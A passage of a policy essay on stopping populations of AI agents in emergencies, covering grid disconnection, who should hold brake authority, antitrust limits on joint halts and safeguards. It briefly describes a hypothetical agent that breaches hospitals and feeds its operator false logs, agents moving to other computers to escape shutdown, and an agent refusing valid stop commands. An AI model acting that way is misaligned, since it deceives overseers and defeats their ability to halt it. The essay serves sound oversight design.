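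The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on one coding rule. Perez classed harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. If the main obstacle is instead the difficulty of detecting it, many of these cases would count as technical gaps. The 80% figure probably overstates how often incidents go unstopped, because an incident that someone stops quietly is less likely to enter a public database.

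### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system quickly enough.

They consider a moderately dangerous system because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in an extreme emergency. They also assume that investigators can identify the hardware it runs on. In their example, a firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so it can't shut the agent down.

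Officials would first have to find that hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. Disconnecting the right site from the grid might still achieve little, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost grid power. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop at best, and it would be weaker still against an agent that could quickly move to other computers.

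A population of agents spread across many data centres would be harder to stop this way, and cutting their power would also affect unrelated customers. Load shedding is fast only because planners prepare every step in advance. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals for stopping AI focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

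## Who should hold the authority

Authority over a population-level brake consists of the power to set its rule in advance, to trigger it, and to override or end it. Because an automatic brake triggers itself, the most important power is setting the rule, which means choosing the signal, the threshold and the action months earlier. Debates about kill switches concentrate on triggering.

### How grids, exchanges and networks divide the powers

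| | Who sets the rule | What triggers the brake | Who overrides or ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American grid | Planning bodies, under a federally approved standard | Relays that detect low frequency | Grid operators, who reconnect customers |
| US stock exchanges | Exchanges, with the securities regulator's approval | A fall in the S&P 500 | The clock, after 15 minutes or at the end of the day |
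| Internet congestion control | Engineers who publish standards, which senders follow voluntarily | Lost packets, which each sender's software detects | Each sender's software, which speeds up again |

On the North American grid, NERC writes the standard for load shedding, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it, and either body can enforce it. Planning bodies then design a scheme for each area, and utilities install the relays and set them as the planners decide. Under the NERC standard, the planners must first answer the utilities' written comments and give reasons for any change they refuse to make. When the frequency falls, the relays shed load without anyone having to make a decision.

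FERC's *Regional Reliability Standard PRC-006-NPCC-1* (2013) shows how closely a regulator can examine a threshold. A rule for the north-eastern grid let existing nuclear units disconnect at frequencies of up to 57.8 Hz, and FERC asked for the technical basis of that number. The regional reliability body answered that load shedding should stop any fall in frequency at or above 58.0 Hz, and that a unit set to 57.8 Hz would not disconnect above that level, even though relay settings can drift by about 0.1 Hz. FERC accepted the explanation.

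NERC applied for approval of the rule in May 2012, FERC approved it in February 2013, and some of the requirements could not take effect before 2016. A threshold for AI agents could be out of date long before such a slow process finished. The regulator could instead approve a formula, such as five standard deviations above the average of the last 30 days, and let the operator recalculate the threshold every day. But a danger that built up gradually would raise its own threshold, so the approval should also limit how far the threshold can move before the operator has to apply again.

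US exchanges write their own halt rules, which need the SEC's approval. In 2016, China's regulator suspended its market's entire halt rule after four days because it was doing harm. Someone also needs the power to suspend an automatic brake for AI agents, or a faulty rule will keep producing the same error.

Nobody can force senders on the internet to obey the standards for congestion control. These standards work partly because ordinary operating systems include them, so most people follow them without knowing it. Makers of popular agent software could build in similar rules for slowing down, although an owner who wanted an advantage could remove them.

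### Six candidates for AI agents

No known body operates a brake across several model providers, so the entries in this table are judgements about what each candidate could do.

| Candidate | Speed | View of the total | Reach | Conflict of interest | Room for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Seconds | Its own models | Agents that use its models | Loses revenue during a halt | Could slow customers that compete with it |
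| Platform or marketplace | Seconds | Everything on its platform | Its own platform | Earns fees on transactions | Could favour its own sellers |
| Industry body under a regulator | Seconds, once members install the brake | All members, if they share counts | Its members | Members restrain themselves | Could burden small companies |
| Sector regulator | Seconds for a rule set in advance, days for a new order | One sector, through companies' reports | Companies it supervises | Fears blame for disasters | Limited if courts can review its decisions |
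| National government | Hours to days | Poor without companies' data | One country | Political and economic aims | High if it need not give reasons |
| International arrangement | Years to agree, then seconds if automatic | Could be global | Countries that join | Rivalry between members | Could become a weapon in that rivalry |

A model provider can act quickly, but it knows only part of what it would need to set a good threshold. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided along the supply chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Companies that adapt a model for a particular purpose often have less technical expertise. Users know their own business best but may never learn of a weakness the developer has found. Some risks also appear only when several companies' technologies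 interact. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single company fully understands how the whole system works.

A legal duty to stop a system can also fall on the wrong company. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the system's legal provider, even though the company that trained the model may still be running it. The duty then moves to the new provider, which, as *The Law of Stop* points out, may have less control over the system than the previous one.

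A marketplace has the best combination of speed and visibility, but it may have to defend its right to block agents. When LinkedIn blocked hiQ from copying data from its site, hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block. More than five years later, a court upheld the ban on copying in LinkedIn's terms of use. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this. A marketplace would therefore be wise to describe its brake in the terms of use that every participant accepts.

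An industry body could cover many marketplaces and model providers if they joined. Reid and colleagues mention Let's Encrypt as an encouraging precedent. It issues free certificates that let browsers connect securely to websites, and it became almost universal without compulsion. But companies have less reason to adopt a brake voluntarily, because it mostly protects other people, whereas a certificate benefits the website that installs it.

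Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together voluntarily to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. According to a later review that Perez cites, one participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Any member who objected could leave. A brake that relied on voluntary cooperation would fail if a large provider left because a halt was too expensive.

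A sector regulator can compel the companies it supervises, and it can restrict a whole class of automated systems without stopping them. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature, under the US road-safety regulator's recall system. The recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. But the recall required a regulatory process, and Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event loses much of its value when AI acts autonomously. A sector regulator would have to approve a brake beforehand and let software trigger it. It would also struggle with agents that cross sectors, such as one that books a flight, insures it and pays for both.

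National governments have the widest legal powers, and they can make companies act quickly. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its model in June 2026. This power is dangerous because it can serve almost any purpose. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

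A government's authority also usually ends at its borders. Hale (2026), in *UK government rejects calls for an AI 'kill switch'*, quotes the objection that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". Courts disagree about how far their orders extend. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove certain search results worldwide, but the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case.

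An international arrangement could cover agents wherever they operate, but countries would have to agree on it first. They might not need a common authority. When several planning bodies share a part of the North American grid that could separate from the rest, NERC's standard lets them adopt one design, assess their designs together, or assess the area separately and send each other any changes they recommend. Countries could begin with the last option, which requires them to exchange findings but leaves each in control of its own brake.

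No candidate does well on every test, which is a reason to divide the powers. A marketplace could operate the brake, because it can measure the total and act within seconds. A regulator could approve the threshold and suspend the rule if it proves harmful. Governments could keep a narrow emergency power for dangers that the rule does not cover. The open internet has no marketplace to operate the brake. The closest substitute there would be separate brakes at large services such as banks, with common rules to keep one brake from causing problems for another.

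### Who may order a stop when the rule is silent

Frazier finds it "dangerously unclear" who triggers an AI kill switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. The rule for an automatic brake settles these questions in advance, but only for dangers its designers foresaw. For any other danger, a person or institution needs the power to order a stop.

The lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that mandatory kill switches come from science fiction and make bad policy. The title's warning is plausible in at least one case, where an attacker gains control of a switch and uses it to shut down services that hospitals or airports need.

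Perez proposes several stopping powers instead of a single switch. Each company that controls a point where an agent can be halted would have to maintain the means to halt it there and use them when ordered. Before an agent is deployed, all the companies needed to stop it would agree on a binding plan. New emergency legislation would let the supervising agency give orders to companies that rent out computing power, host models or carry agents' requests to their tools. The agency could give these orders only to avert serious and imminent harm, and it would have to specify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to others.

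When more people have the power to stop agents, an attacker has more people to impersonate. Perez therefore wants every command to carry proof of who sent it and of that person's authority to order that particular stop. The agent should not be involved in checking the command, because it could then refuse a valid one.

Several parties with power over one system can also interfere with each other. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, where hand brakes and air brakes together held it. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people. Similarly, if a model provider halted all output while a bank's agents were cancelling wrong payments, it would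 stop the cancellations as well as any further wrong payments. A joint plan has to settle such cases beforehand.

Unlike a population-level brake, Perez's emergency orders require an official to identify a specific activity and show that harm is imminent, which takes time and some attribution. The automatic brake could slow everything for a few minutes while officials find out whether a narrower order would be enough.

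### Competition law and joint halts

Reid and colleagues raise two obstacles to a joint halt: nobody has convened the operators, and it is unclear what legal cover they would have. One legal risk is that an operator that halts agents may break a promise to customers to keep a service running. Another arises under competition law, because companies that run a brake together agree to restrict their output at the same time and may exchange data about their traffic. When competitors do either, they invite suspicion that they are protecting their profits.

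This became a practical issue in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace the development of their most advanced models. The heads of three other leading companies endorsed the idea the same day. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

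AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term means building barriers against competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubts the sincerity of companies that want more safety rules and an exemption together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks.

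Antitrust relief for AI collaboration also has supporters. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried to legislate an exemption. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

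In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Several thought courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

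Another expert doubted that courts may count safety as a benefit, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Court rejected that argument. This is the most serious objection to a joint brake, whose main benefit is safety. But a brake that keeps a market working also protects competition in it, so its defenders would have an argument that the engineers lacked. The Chamber did not name the experts or count their answers, so the exercise is a better guide to the arguments than to how many lawyers hold each view.

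The suit and the experts' answers concern new models and capabilities. A brake on deployed agents would restrict companies much less, because it might only slow the agents for ten minutes at a threshold fixed in advance, and every company would remain free to develop what it likes. To reduce the remaining risk, an independent body could collect the traffic counts using a method such as secure aggregation, so that no company learns another's figures. The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both agencies are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The update would be a good opportunity to address emergency halts.

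A marketplace that sets a brake for its own participants would probably face less difficulty, because model providers would not have to agree among themselves. A regulator-approved rule would also be easier to defend than a private agreement, although approval alone may not remove every antitrust risk.

### Automatic rules or human judgement

People can fail to press a stop button even when the danger is visible and they need no permission. On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and got caught in the steps. *The Law of Stop* recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later. An official who had to halt thousands of businesses' agents on uncertain evidence would have much stronger reasons to hesitate.

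Refineries and chemical plants avoid this problem with safety systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions, as Feldgoise and colleagues note. Automatic rules are also harder to abuse in the moment. A minister can't trip the brake to punish a company, and an operator can't delay it to please a large customer. But the people who write the rule can still build in favours, such as exemptions, and outsiders may be able to trip the brake on purpose.

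The main disadvantage of automatic brakes is that they sometimes trip when there is no danger. Suppose a signal crosses its threshold ten times a year, only one crossing involves real danger, and each halt costs users $1 million. An automatic brake halts the agents all ten times, which costs $10 million a year, but it acts soon enough to prevent all the damage. A person who checks each crossing for three minutes and always judges correctly orders only one halt, which costs $1 million, but the damage grows during those three minutes.

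| Growth of the damage | Yearly cost with an automatic brake | Yearly cost with a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a minute | $10 million | $4 million |
| $3 million a minute | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 million a minute | $10 million | $31 million |

Human judgement is therefore better when damage is slow, and an automatic rule is better when it is fast. Real officials also make mistakes, which strengthens the case for an automatic rule.

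Sharing authority between an automatic brake and people avoids much of the need to choose between them. The brake could automatically impose a mild slowdown for ten minutes, so that damage grew more slowly while people checked the situation and decided whether to end the slowdown early, extend it or order a full pause.

People are also needed to handle dangers that the rule does not cover. During the Flash Crash of 2010, the rules would not have allowed a market-wide halt so late in the day even if the market had fallen to the first threshold. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, the danger came from voltage, which the relays did not measure. Someone with the power to act outside the rule might have helped in the first case, but the collapse in the second was probably too fast for anyone to stop.

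If several companies share that power, the number of votes required matters a great deal. Suppose five officials are on call, and each has a 90% chance of responding in time. Those who respond recognise a real emergency, but in a false alarm each has a 1% chance of wrongly voting for a halt.

| Votes needed for a halt | Halt goes ahead in a real emergency | Halt goes ahead in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
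| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | almost never |

Requiring unanimity would block two in five necessary halts because at least one of the five officials did not answer the phone. Requiring three votes gives almost as much protection against mistaken halts without blocking so many necessary ones. This calculation assumes that the officials err independently. If they all rely on the same false report, requiring more votes protects much less. Officials whose companies lose money during a halt may also share a bias towards doing nothing, so at least some of the five should come from outside the industry.

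Overriding an automatic trip should require stricter conditions than ordering an extra trip manually. If a single company could override a trip, the company with the most to lose from it would be tempted to do so every time. An override should therefore require several votes and a recorded reason, and it should not be available in the first few minutes after the trip, when nobody yet knows whether the danger is real.

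### Safeguards

A halt should end automatically unless someone justifies extending it. Perez wants emergency orders to expire after a short period fixed by law, unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. The harm from a halt can outlast it. After the US suspended deepwater drilling in 2010, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater drilling permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A halt of AI agents would be far shorter, but customers who switch to another supplier during it may not return.

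An expiry date could release the agents while the danger remains, which is another reason to keep the brake active during a restart. After two or three trips in a row, the operator should have to bring in people to look for a lasting fix.

Whoever operates the brake should publish the reasons each time it is used. For an automatic trip, the operator can simply list the readings, the threshold, the agents affected and the exemptions. A human order needs a fuller explanation, because it does not follow from a rule set in advance. In June 2026, the US government disclosed no specific finding when it ordered Anthropic to restrict its models, which made the decision hard to contest. If publication would help an attacker, the government could give the evidence to a judge or an independent reviewer instead.

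Later review has two separate purposes. It lets an owner challenge a halt, which has to happen within hours or days to be of any use, and it shows whether the brake worked. When part of the North American grid breaks away and its frequency falls far enough to start load shedding, planners must assess how the scheme performed within a year and, if they find faults, reassess the design within two years of the event. For AI agents, a deadline of weeks would suit better because the population changes so quickly.

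The review should also cover occasions when the brake failed to trip, which are easy to overlook because no owner complains about halted agents. Banks and hospitals may notice the harm first, but the EU's AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the system's provider before the authority. Perez wants the provider and the authority to receive the report at the same time. Credible evidence from such a company would then oblige the authority to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Services such as banks and hospitals could use the same right to ask for a lower threshold after the brake misses a danger.

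It is fair to compensate owners for their losses, since the brake deliberately stops agents that did nothing wrong. But administering payments for every small delay could cost more than the delays themselves, and an operator that had to pay alone would have a reason to set the threshold too high. A shared fund for large losses would avoid both problems. Suppose a halt costs 10,000 owners $1 million in total, and 50 of them lose $16,000 each. A fund that covers losses above $1,000 would pay those 50 owners $750,000, or $75 for each of the 10,000 owners. The fund should exclude any owner who tripped the brake on purpose, which investigators can establish afterwards.

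The operator also needs legal protection, or fear of lawsuits will make it hesitate. The law could protect an operator that followed the approved rule in good faith, but leave it liable if it departed from the rule without good reason. This would answer part of the question about legal cover that Reid and colleagues raise.

Finally, everyone involved has to practise. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while AI is interrupted, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Only a drill can show whether they can do this. The authority should take part with its own systems switched off, because officials who depend on AI agents to monitor an emergency may find that their order has stopped those agents too.
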